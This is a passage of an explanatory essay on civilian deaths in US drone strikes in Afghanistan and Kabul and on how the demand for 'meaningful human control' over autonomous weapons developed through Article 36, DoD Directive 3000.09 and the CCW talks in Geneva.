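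Said recommended procedures to counter that bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how teams check for civilians before one. He left any punishment to the chain of command, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone. The full investigation is classified, so outsiders cannot examine the Kabul decision as closely as Holder examined the one in Uruzgan.

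Said repeatedly warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out in a short time and under great threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that his account raises doubts about the basic method. Uruzgan is some evidence against Said, because the crew there also settled early on an explanation and fitted hours of ambiguous video to it. However, that crew belonged to a different operation and never fired, and two notorious failures cannot show how often such decisions go wrong.

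### Were drones worse than crewed aircraft?

The best-known figure comes from Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the US military. In a 2018 paper for the research organisation CNA, he reported that drones in Afghanistan caused civilian-casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft. The figure came from his 2013 study for the military, which, according to press reports at the time, covered air strikes from mid-2010 to mid-2011.

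Lewis counted incidents, so a strike that killed one civilian weighed as much as one that killed 40. The rate is presumably the share of strikes that harmed civilians, but the 2018 paper gives no totals for strikes or incidents. A tenfold difference based on 30 drone incidents would be far stronger evidence than one based on three. If Lewis assigned each incident to the aircraft that fired, a case like Uruzgan would count against crewed helicopters, even though a drone crew supplied the mistaken reports.

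To explain the difference, Lewis pointed to a complicated chain of command and to information that did not pass between organisations. He also thought that drones' reputation for precision had led forces to adopt inadequate procedures. He did not think the aircraft itself was the cause, since its cameras and small missiles should have reduced harm. He cautioned that the result applied to that period and setting.

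Other comparisons have given different answers. In 2016 an article in E-International Relations criticized a claim by Micah Zenko and Amelia May Wolf in *Foreign Policy* that drones outside conventional battlefields killed 35 times as many civilians as crewed aircraft did on those battlefields. Zenko and Wolf had counted each bomb or missile from crewed aircraft separately but each drone strike only once, although a strike often uses several missiles. They had also compared about seven years of drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia with two years of mostly crewed strikes in Iraq and Syria, where the fighting was quite different. Lewis's comparison avoids this second problem because it covers only Afghanistan, though drones and jets may have flown different kinds of missions there.

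The same article gives Afghan figures for 2015 that seem to contradict Lewis. Drones carried out 91 of 135 American strikes but caused only 14 of at least 60 civilian deaths. However, 42 civilians died in a single attack by a crewed AC-130 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. If the total includes all of them, the other 43 crewed strikes killed about four civilians, or one for every 11 strikes, compared with one for every six or seven drone strikes. Leaving out the hospital attack therefore reverses the ranking of drones and crewed aircraft. Lewis's method would have counted that attack as one incident among many, although it accounts for most of the year's deaths. Counting incidents and counting deaths are both valid, but with so few strikes they can easily give different results.

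Comparing drone strikes over time shows a firmer pattern. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where drones made about 95 per cent of the strikes, the average number of civilians killed per strike fell from about 1.7 in 2009 to 0.05 in 2015. Differences in reporting and in the fighting may explain some of the fall. But the aircraft changed far too little to explain so large a fall, and the rules for choosing targets became stricter in those years. This fits Lewis's view that how people use a drone matters more than the drone itself.

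### What NATO changed from 2009

NATO's force in Afghanistan had tried to reduce civilian deaths before McChrystal took command. In 2005 President Hamid Karzai obtained rules for approving operations, and commanders issued directives in 2007 and 2008, but the worst incidents continued. In May 2009 an American operation at Bala Baluk killed at least 26 civilians, by the US military's estimate.

McChrystal made the protection of civilians a priority. Planners began to look for risks to civilians before an operation and to prepare alternatives, such as placing snipers in advance so that troops under fire had less need to call for artillery or bombs. Drones and other surveillance aircraft spent more time establishing the pattern of life around a possible target, so that troops would be less likely to mistake ordinary activity for a threat. American soldiers deploying to Afghanistan received a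 handbook of lessons from earlier incidents. Most of these measures moved decisions from the moment of attack to an earlier, calmer stage.

CNA reports that civilian casualties caused by the NATO force then fell, with no apparent harm to its missions and no increase in its own losses. The paper gives no figure for the fall, but United Nations counts give a rough idea of its size. In 2009, air strikes accounted for 61 per cent of the 596 civilian deaths that the UN attributed to NATO and Afghan forces, or about 360. In 2014, the NATO force's air strikes killed 104 civilians. But foreign troops were leaving by then and fighting less, so the new measures can explain only part of the difference. The gains were also fragile. In 2015, air strikes killed 103 civilians, almost as many as the year before, although there were little more than a third as many strikes. The strike on the Kunduz hospital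 caused many of those deaths.

The Uruzgan strike came about eight months after McChrystal's changes. McHale thought it went against the intent of McChrystal's 2009 directive, though it broke no rule. The commander had waited and watched, much as the new approach encouraged, but nobody used the time to find out who the passengers were. In Kabul, according to McKenzie, the strike cell acted without establishing any pattern of life because it believed an attack was close.

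### Bad information or a formality

Lewis takes such cases as evidence that a person at the trigger gives civilians only limited protection. About half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification, in which troops deliberately attacked people they wrongly believed to be fighters. Misidentification also happened without drones. In May 2011, soldiers at a mountain post in Kunar province saw people moving rocks on the next ridge, with what looked like a weapon slung over one person's back. The soldiers had come under attack every day that week, and their commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles, and the attack killed one girl and wounded four others.

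On this reading, the remedy is better information and organisation throughout the targeting process, and machines might supply some of it. Lewis suggests software that learns what normal activity looks like or improves estimates of civilian harm. He also argues that if autonomous weapons made fewer such mistakes than people, using them might count as one of the precautions the law requires. But he warns that people may trust a computer's recommendations too readily, a tendency later experiments measured.

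Holder draws almost the opposite lesson from Uruzgan, arguing that the crew and the controller treated the conditions for attack as requirements to satisfy. They needed weapons, adult men and a hostile manoeuvre, and they concluded that they had found all three, although the passengers were unarmed families who were driving away. Holder thinks they sincerely believed that the passengers were Taliban, and that the search for permission gave them no reason to question that belief. Humans gave approval throughout, but this did little to test whether the decision was right.

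The transcript shows that the rules and the people applying them imposed some restraint, which counts against calling the approval an empty formality. The gunship's crew held back because they could not confirm any weapons, and the need for evidence delayed the attack for hours. The helicopter crews stopped firing as soon as they saw signs of women and children, although by then they had destroyed the vehicles. Holder acknowledges that he studied only one operation, and that no comparable records exist to show whether other crews behaved the same way.

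One way to choose between the two readings is to ask what better software would have changed. In Kabul, a program that reliably picked out people in video might have flagged the child nobody saw, and the cell might have waited, which supports Lewis. In Uruzgan, trained analysts had already reported seeing children three hours before the attack. Lewis writes that the ground forces did not know of this report, but the controller heard a weakened version and carried on. A computer's alert would have reached the same people, who could have explained it away too.

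Lewis and Holder agree that obeying the law of war is not enough to protect civilians, since investigators judged both the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes lawful. They disagree about how much better information would help. The Uruzgan transcript suggests that it would help only if someone were willing to use it to challenge the first explanation. Nobody recorded in the transcript argued that the passengers might be civilians, and it was nobody's job to do so.

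## 2012 to 2014: how the demand for meaningful human control arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose from a worry that people would stop choosing targets at all, rather than choose the wrong ones, as they had in Uruzgan and Kabul. In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) to press for limits on military robots.

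ICRAC was initially concerned with remotely piloted aircraft as well as autonomous weapons, and wanted to restrict the aircraft's range and armament. In 2010, experts it brought to Berlin warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

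Drones made autonomous weapons easier to imagine. A Reaper already carried cameras, computers and missiles, so the main thing left to replace was the crew's judgement. Opponents of autonomous weapons objected to a machine choosing the target, whoever the target was, while a critic of American drone strikes in Pakistan might object to the choice of targets, or to killing people outside a war zone, without objecting to the aircraft.

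### The call for a ban

Article 36 called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic drew far more attention with *Losing Humanity*, published on 19 November that year. They asked governments to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, which some experts expected within 20 to 30 years. They argued that such weapons could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and would lack the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from firing. They also foresaw an accountability gap, in which no person could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful attack. The commander might have been unable to foresee what the machine would do, and the programmer might have finished work on it years earlier.

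Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted the ban to cover fully autonomous weapons. They counted a weapon as fully autonomous if nobody supervised it, or if its supervisor had so little influence that they were out of the loop in practice. They were already considering the quality of supervision, though they had no name for the standard.

Two days later, on 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09. No other country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a commentary for ICRAC, Gubrud (2012) wrote that the directive looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of the proposed ban, because the Department presumed that it would develop and use such weapons under certain guidelines. A working group had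 drafted the directive, so it is very unlikely to have been written in two days as a reply to *Losing Humanity*. Paul Scharre, who led that group, later published an annotated version of the revised directive (Scharre (2023)).

### Directive 3000.09

The directive mainly determines how much scrutiny a new weapon receives. Every American weapon has to comply with the ordinary purchasing rules and pass a legal review. For some weapons, the US Department of Defense added a second review by three senior officials, who in 2012 were its heads of policy and acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to approve each of these weapons before formal development and again before troops received it.

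Before development, the three officials checked the design and the plans for testing it. If the weapon could not finish an attack within the time its commander intended, it had to break off or ask an operator for further instructions. Before the weapon entered service, they checked that tests had covered realistic conditions, including an enemy who tried to deceive it, and that operators had learned its limits. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense could waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

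Three kinds of weapon were exempt from the senior review in 2012. The first was semi-autonomous weapons, because an operator selected their targets. The second was supervised autonomous weapons that defended a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. Phalanx, the US Navy's defensive gun, fits this description. The third was autonomous weapons that used non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. An autonomous weapon that hunted for radars, as the Harpy does, or that selected people as targets would have needed the review, but the Department did not prohibit either kind.

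The directive excluded some weapons, including mines, cyber weapons and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The Department gave laser-guided munitions as an example of the last group, so its policy on autonomy did not cover most of the Hellfires that drones fired in Afghanistan.

All the weapons it did cover had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department did not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government said the term was flexible and the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. The reviewing officials therefore decide what is appropriate case by case, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a given weapon should have failed the review.

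### What the Department changed in 2023

The Department amended the directive in May 2017 and reissued it in January 2023. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Department said that the core was unchanged and that the reissue responded to new technology, a changed security environment and its own reorganisation. The phrase about human judgment stayed word for word, but the review rules changed more than the Department implied.

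| Weapon and use | Rule in 2012 | Rule in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Normally no senior review. On an uncrewed platform, it must not pick new targets if the link fails | No senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode. No separate rule on lost links |
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed base or vehicle against objects | No senior review | No senior review, even if the weapon stands some way from the base |
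| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects | Senior review | No senior review |
| Autonomous jamming of equipment | No senior review | No senior review |
| Other autonomous weapons, including any that select people | Senior review twice | Senior review twice |

The rule on lost links mattered most for armed drones. Under the 2012 text, if a drone lost contact with its crew, a semi-autonomous weapon on board could not choose targets that nobody had selected. Under the 2023 text, a drone designed to choose new targets after losing contact would presumably count as an autonomous weapon and go to the senior officials, who could approve it. The Department thus seems to have replaced a fixed design limit with officials' decisions on each weapon.

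Other changes made the requirements stricter. The US Department of Defense now wanted a weapon to stay within the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the time frame. It required a new review if changes to an approved weapon's software or intended targets went beyond what officials had approved. Any artificial intelligence in the weapon had to meet the Department's ethical principles, which require the relevant staff to understand the technology and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. A new working group advises the senior officials. The waiver clause no longer rules out waiving the legal review, although another part of the directive still requires the armed forces to carry one out.

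Human Rights Watch objected in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that the directive did not bind the CIA, which had also used armed drones. It asked the Department to be open about its reviews and to use waivers sparingly. Laws since passed for the 2024 to 2026 budget years require the Department to notify Congress of changes to the directive and of any waiver, and to report to it every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Department has approved and deployed.

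President Trump ordered another update to the directive on 5 June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the secretary of war, as the defence secretary is now called, 90 days to issue an update ensuring that AI systems "respect the chain of command", and told him to review the directive every year. It is unclear whether the Department met the 3 September deadline. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

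Two months before that order, the Pentagon had revised its separate doctrine on targeting without announcing it. In the revision, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. It says that humans currently initiate the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

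### A UN report and a British contradiction

In 2013 the call for a ban gained support from Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In a report dated 9 April, he asked all states to stop testing, producing, transferring and using what he called lethal autonomous robotics until they had agreed on international rules. This moratorium would leave a permanent ban for later discussion.

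Heyns, who also reported on drones that year, argued that drones had moved soldiers physically away from the killing and that autonomous robots would detach them from the decision to kill as well. He accepted that robots might behave better than people in some ways, since they would not shoot out of panic or revenge. But he argued that if it was wrong in itself for a machine to decide who should die, no improvement in accuracy could justify it.

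On 23 April 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Article 36 hosted the event and published a paper on British policy the same day, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). The organisation is named after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Its paper, *Killer Robots* (2013), contains the first known use of "meaningful human control" in this debate, and UNIDIR credits the organisation with the term.

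Two British statements prompted the paper. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a doctrine note published by the Ministry of Defence in 2011 had seemed to allow attacks without human approval. It described an uncrewed aircraft that searched an area for one type of target and reported what it found to a supervisor, who could then authorise an attack. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors, without authorisation. It described this as entirely legal, provided that the system properly applied the law of war and the rules of engagement.

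The Ministry did not claim that such a system existed. It expected testing to be slow and extremely expensive, and thought that distinction and proportionality would probably require artificial intelligence, which it expected in less than 15 years. Its note does not strictly contradict Lord Astor, since a government may decide against something it considers lawful.

Article 36 argued that the government needed to act whichever view of the law it took. If it thought fully autonomous attacks were already illegal, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If it thought they were legal, only its own policy prevented them, which was a stronger reason for a treaty. The Foreign Office considered the existing law sufficient and had no plans to call for a ban.

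Article 36 also rejected the Ministry's suggestion that proportionality was a hard problem for a machine to "solve". The law does not fix the point at which civilian harm becomes excessive, so someone has to make a moral judgement. In Article 36's view, the law has authority partly because people who could break it choose to comply, and a machine makes no such choice. This argument would apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who judges weapons only by the harm they do.

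The promise of human control was also weak in practice, because almost any weapon could satisfy it. A minister repeated Lord Astor's promise in the House of Commons that June. He acknowledged that some defensive systems could operate automatically, but said a person was always "involved in setting the parameters", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). Article 36 had already argued in April that setting parameters was not enough.

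The paper therefore listed what control over an attack would require, at a minimum:

- The operator and the planners know enough about the target area, why the system has suggested a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and in the longer term.
- A person starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

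These conditions can also go unmet when no machine selects the target. In Uruzgan, the ground commander approved the attack without knowing enough about who was in the vehicles. Article 36 later published longer lists of conditions.

### The roaming robot and the fire button

In November 2013, Article 36 set out the reasoning behind the phrase in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum for diplomats about to discuss autonomous weapons at a CCW meeting in Geneva. The memorandum starts from two cases that Article 36 expected every government to reject.

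In one case, a weapon roams freely and kills people without reporting back to anyone. Article 36 thought no state was likely to defend this. In the other, a person sits at the controls and presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, knowing nothing else about the target. The person is in the loop for every shot but adds nothing to the decision, because a wire between the light and the trigger would produce the same attacks.

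If a weapon that roams without human control is unacceptable, some human control is necessary. But the fire-button example shows that a person can be present, and even press the button, without having that control. Governments that accept both points have to say what else the person must know or be able to do. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" for these further requirements and asked states to define them.

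The reasoning does not show where acceptable control begins, because both cases are extreme and almost all real weapons fall between them. The Predator crew in Uruzgan had far more information than a light, and their assessment was still wrong. UNIDIR noted that "meaningful" is subjective, but doubted that states needed a precise definition. The law of war already forbids "unnecessary suffering" without defining it. That comparison only partly helps Article 36, because a weapon's designer needs to know beforehand what level of control will be accepted.

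Article 36 cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter to show that the public shared its concern. She found that 55 per cent opposed autonomous weapons, with opposition highest among active-duty troops. The survey is more relevant to the roaming weapon than to the button, because people can oppose autonomous weapons without agreeing on how much a human operator has to know.

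### Why "over individual attacks"

The full demand was for meaningful human control "over individual attacks". Article 36 explained that phrase using the example of the sensor-fused artillery shell, which several armies already had. A commander picks a target area and fires the shell over it. Its sensors search the ground for something that matches a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first match. The commander does not choose the vehicle, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match.

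The commander still has considerable control because the area is small and the search is short. A commander who has just looked at the area can know whether a school bus is there and decide not to fire. Suppose the same sensor is on a drone that carries ten warheads and circles over a whole province for a day. The target description is just as good, but the commander is now approving up to ten strikes in places nobody has checked, against vehicles that may not yet have set out.

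Article 36 objected to this on legal grounds. The lawfulness of an attack depends on the circumstances at the time, so one approval at the start of the day cannot cover ten strikes. Article 36 accepted that a single attack may involve several targets, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need a separate, timely assessment.

Without the words "over individual attacks", a government could claim to control a weapon because it controlled the programme, the deployment or the general policy. Article 36 also feared that better sensors would become an excuse for letting weapons search wider areas for longer. There was a precedent for limits on time in a 1907 agreement between states that drifting sea mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

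But the wording leaves open where one attack ends and the next begins. If a swarm of drones destroys a column of 20 tanks in ten minutes, a commander may reasonably call it one attack. It is less clear whether it is still one attack if the tanks have scattered through three villages by the time the last drones arrive.

### Control or judgment

American officials have preferred "judgment" to "control" throughout. They object that control concerns the operation of a machine, while the law concerns a person's decision to use force. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, the US government gave the example of an operator who controls every part of a weapon but exercises hardly any judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever strikes it recommends. Conversely, a ship's captain who switches on an automatic gun because missiles are approaching has made a considered decision, although nobody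 aims the individual shots.

The American example of a person who gives approval by pressing a button without thinking is nearly the same as Article 36's, so the two sides agree that such approval is worth little. Article 36 had added "meaningful" to "control" to exclude that case, so the American example is a stronger objection to "human control" alone, as in the British promise, than to "meaningful human control".

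UNIDIR gave the main reply, calling judgment "more passive" than control. A commander can exercise judgment once, at launch, and then be unable to intervene when a bus drives into the area. Control suggests that someone can still act on what they learn, or has at least limited the weapon so tightly that little can change after launch. The word "appropriate" weakens the American wording further, because the government that uses the weapon decides what is appropriate.

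The Department itself had used the word "control" in its 2012 directive, which counted a weapon with automatic tracking or aiming as semi-autonomous only if people kept control over the choice of targets. Autonomous weapons cannot meet that condition, so requiring it of every weapon would have banned them. The Department required judgment instead, which let it allow autonomous weapons as long as people decided carefully when and where to use them.

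Both sides can accept a sensor-fused shell fired at ground that somebody has just examined, but they disagree about a drone that searches a province for a day. Officials could approve the drone under the American wording if they trusted the testing and the commander had good reasons to launch it. Good reasons at launch would not be enough for attacks hours later under Article 36's wording.

### Geneva, May 2014

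The CCW's member states agreed in November 2013 to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Meaningful human control became one of its main themes. According to UNIDIR, many states welcomed the idea as a useful basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more study. UNIDIR said the idea appealed partly because people without technical training could discuss it. It also let diplomats discuss what they expected of people without first predicting what machines would be able to do.

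As the phrase spread, speakers often left out "over individual attacks". Some meant control over the weapon, others over its critical functions, and others over each attack. UNIDIR found a similar split over how people would exercise control. Some thought an operator had to take every decision to strike, while others thought it could be enough to design a weapon that behaved reliably and predictably. States could therefore endorse the phrase without agreeing on anything that would rule out a particular weapon.

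UNIDIR also asked how anyone could keep control when an enemy had jammed the link to a weapon, or when two advanced forces fought faster than people could follow. Armed forces have the strongest reasons to want autonomy in these situations, so a rule that exempted such situations would not cover much of what campaigners feared.

Another difficulty was that, by Scharre's calculation, large numbers of uncontroversial weapons already in service would fail one set of minimum standards proposed at the meeting. Article 36 had tried to avoid this problem in November by asking states to explain first how they kept control over the weapons they already had. UNIDIR suggested a similar exercise for Phalanx and Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, to find out why such automatic systems had caused so little alarm.

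The campaigners soon began using the phrase in their definitions. In its 2013 review of the American directive, Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets "without human intervention". Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes them as weapons that would do so "without meaningful human control". Under the newer definition, a weapon could count as fully autonomous even if someone pressed a button before every shot.

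## 2015: drones in Afghanistan and the debate on human control

In 2015, while diplomats discussed weapons that would choose their own targets, drones flown by human crews became the US Air Force's main means of attack in Afghanistan. They released about 530 bombs and missiles there that year, 56 per cent of the Air Force's total, up from 5 per cent in 2011. Reuters published these figures in April 2016 from previously unreported Air Force data.

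### Why the drones' share rose

Drones released about half as many weapons in Afghanistan in 2015 as in 2014, their peak year there, even as their share of the total rose. President Obama had predicted in 2013 that withdrawing troops would reduce the need for drone strikes, and in absolute terms it did.

Crewed aircraft reduced their weapon releases even more sharply than drones did after NATO's combat mission ended in December 2014. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Afghanistan*, a record of American strikes, gives the Air Force's total for 2015 as 947 weapons, which leaves about 417 for crewed aircraft. Because 2015 was the first year in which drones released the majority, crewed aircraft must have released at least as many weapons in 2014 as the drones' total of roughly 1,060. The crewed total therefore fell by about 60 per cent or more, and the drones' total by about half.

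The contrast with 2011, at the height of the American troop increase, is greater. Drones released somewhat under 300 weapons that year, a little over half as many as in 2015. If that was 5 per cent of the total, crewed aircraft released roughly 5,000. The drones' total nearly doubled over the next four years, but their share rose mostly because crewed aircraft left the war.

Drones suited a war with few troops. Washington limited how many Americans could serve in Afghanistan, and only about 200 of the nearly 1,000 people who flew and supported the drones had to be in the country. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Navicky, who commanded a drone squadron at Kandahar, said that commanders could sometimes accept more risk with an uncrewed aircraft. The Air Force had been reducing its drone operation too, until commanders reversed the reduction at the end of 2015. Drones accounted for 61 per cent of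 the roughly 300 weapons released in the first three months of 2016.

These figures cover only the Air Force. The CIA, the Army and special operations units had smaller fleets, so part of the change may come from work moving between organisations. The figures also count weapons rather than attacks. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found reports of 235 or 236 American strikes in 2015, without separating drones from other aircraft, and the Air Force recorded 411 flights on which an aircraft released at least one weapon. The E-International Relations article that compared civilian deaths from drones and crewed aircraft that year counted only 135 strikes. It probably missed many, which makes its comparison even less reliable.

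The 56 per cent figure measures only how often people attacked from a distance. Navicky called his aircraft "remotely piloted", and the explanation does not involve a machine taking over any decision.

### What the Haymaker documents counted

On 15 October 2015 The Intercept, an American news site, published "The Drone Papers", an eight-part series using documents from an anonymous insider, as Addady reported in *Details of US drone program revealed by new leaker* (2015). The series gave more detail about how Americans chose targets in Afghanistan. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes Operation Haymaker, a special operations campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in the mountains of north-eastern Afghanistan. Each mission was meant to capture or kill one particular person, and the military called a success a "jackpot". One table in the documents covers five months of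 2012.

| | Ground raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets captured or killed | 13 | 19 |
| People captured | 61 | – |
| People reported killed | 2 | 155 |

The military calculated success rates by dividing jackpots by missions, which gave 70 per cent for airstrikes and 48 per cent for raids. This measure leaves out everyone else who died. If the 155 people killed in airstrikes include the 19 intended targets, 88 per cent of the dead were not the intended targets. If the 19 are additional, the figure is 89 per cent. The documents don't show which is correct, but both figures are consistent with The Intercept's finding of nearly nine in ten.

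Some of the nine in ten may have been fighters, such as men who died beside a Taliban commander, and the military labelled all 155 dead "enemy killed in action". But the insider said that forces gave this label to unidentified men of military age unless evidence showed that they were not enemies. If so, the label is weak evidence that they were fighters, and the documents offer no other way to tell who was a civilian. The American special operations command declined to comment because the campaign was still classified.

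Crewed aircraft carried out some of the strikes. The insider said drones carried out nine in ten, but this was one person's rough estimate. The figures also predate the 2015 debate by three years.

One case in the documents illustrates what people knew when they approved a strike. On 30 October 2012, American officers asked permission to kill Qari Munib, whom they described as a Taliban subcommander in Kunar province. Before anyone fired, intercepted signals had to match him, a drone had to keep him on video, someone had to identify him by sight within 24 hours of the strike, and the risk to bystanders had to be low. The officers rated their confidence between nine and ten on a scale of one to ten.

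Less than a week later they picked up signals at a compound where they believed Munib slept. A Reaper filmed a man there in a robe and a white cap, and analysts matched him to signals they had linked to Munib. The crew fired after he walked up a ridge with two other men, returned to the compound and came out again. Staff recorded one enemy killed but had not yet confirmed that he was Munib. NATO then announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib in Kunar on 8 November, about four days after the drone strike. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike or the drone killed another man.

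People chose Munib, set the conditions, watched the compound and fired. The strike therefore met Article 36's 2013 request that a person start each attack by a positive action. Article 36 had also asked that the people involved know enough about the target, and it is much more doubtful that they did, partly for technical reasons. Haymaker relied on equipment that imitated a mobile phone mast to locate a particular SIM card. This identified a phone, but somebody still had to establish who was carrying it.

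### The April meeting in Geneva

From 13 to 17 April 2015, 90 countries took part in the CCW's second informal meeting on autonomous weapons, a different kind of weapon from the drones used in Afghanistan. Wareham (2015), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describes the meeting in the campaign's *Report on Activities*. Of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate, 18 expressed interest in meaningful human control. About two-thirds used that phrase or a similar one, such as "effective" or "adequate" control.

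France thought the concept of meaningful human control too vague. The United States held to its own policy of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Israel asked others to keep an open mind about weapons that might improve compliance with the law. Only the United States and Israel explicitly left open the option of acquiring fully autonomous weapons. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire them, but did not support a new law.

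States and campaigners also drew different conclusions from the phrase "meaningful human control". The Campaign considered requiring such control equivalent to banning fully autonomous weapons, since a duty to keep control would prohibit weapons that operated without it. Heyns, the UN rapporteur who had called for a moratorium in 2013, now told the meeting that armed forces "can and should" use autonomous weapons in war as long as people kept meaningful control over them. According to the Advisory Council on International Affairs, he was also open to the idea that limits on area and time, set in advance, might be a form of control.

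If Heyns was right about that, the requirement would permit a weapon such as the Harpy when its user had chosen the search area carefully. The two rules have the same effect only if a person must exercise control while the weapon is selecting its target.

Few states wanted a ban. The Dutch council counted five supporters: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Wareham also lists Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine, which she says backed a ban for the first time at this meeting, and notes that Egypt was absent. By either count, fewer than one in ten of the countries attending supported a ban. The ICRC told the meeting it was not calling for a ban or a moratorium at that time.

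### The open letter of July

On 28 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter signed by more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs who wanted a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They feared a military arms race in artificial intelligence and thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. By November, 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had joined the call, according to the Dutch peace organisation PAX (2015).

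The word "offensive" excluded defensive weapons such as the Goalkeeper gun from the ban. The phrase "beyond meaningful human control" narrowed it further, though the letter did not define the phrase. The signatories also expressly excluded remotely piloted drones for which people make all the targeting decisions, so the ban did not cover the Reapers over Afghanistan. The letter's example of an autonomous weapon was an armed quadcopter that could search for and kill people who met preset criteria.

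### The Dutch report

The Dutch government had asked for advice in April, just before the Geneva meeting. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee of international lawyers finished their report in October. They preferred "meaningful human control" to "judgment", which they thought implied supervision more than control, and gave it at least three components, borrowed from a paper of March 2015 by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

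- People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Designers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, and the people who use it have proper training.

The council applied all three to the whole targeting process. Commanders did not have to gather the information themselves, or even see the target. A fighter pilot often fires at an aircraft visible only on the instruments, and the council thought the information from those instruments could be enough for a lawful decision.

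On this view, people would lose control of a weapon once they could no longer predict its behaviour or explain afterwards what it had done. A weapon that rewrote its own rules based on experience might reach that point. The council did not rule this out in the long term, but it expected weapons to remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years.

#### Accountability

The council disagreed with campaigners who saw an accountability gap. It argued that the law of war forbids anyone to deploy a weapon without sufficient certainty that the attack will be lawful, so a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon without that certainty has already done something wrong, whatever the weapon then does. In its view, responsibility shifts from the soldier who picks a target to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it. The weapon's complexity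 does not excuse the commander, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do ought not to deploy it.

Under Dutch law, prosecutors would need to prove only that the commander knowingly accepted a substantial risk, for example by using the weapon in a situation it was not designed for, not that the crime was deliberate. The council acknowledged a possible gap at the International Criminal Court, because the court's statute requires intent and knowledge, and most scholars think this excludes recklessness. The council relied on national courts to fill that gap.

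It also rejected other writers' suggestion of applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but a machine is not a subordinate and nobody can punish it.

This shows that somebody could be held legally responsible, but not that anybody would be. People made every decision in Uruzgan and Kabul, yet investigators found no breach of the law of war in either case, and after Kabul the Pentagon disciplined no one. The council expected intent to be hard to prove and individual victims to struggle to sue a foreign state. It wanted designers to build recorders into autonomous weapons. Philip Alston, Heyns's predecessor at the UN, had complained that existing uncrewed weapons stored no information for investigating unlawful acts. His complaint seems too sweeping, given how much investigators learned from the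 recordings of the Uruzgan crew.

#### A moratorium on what?

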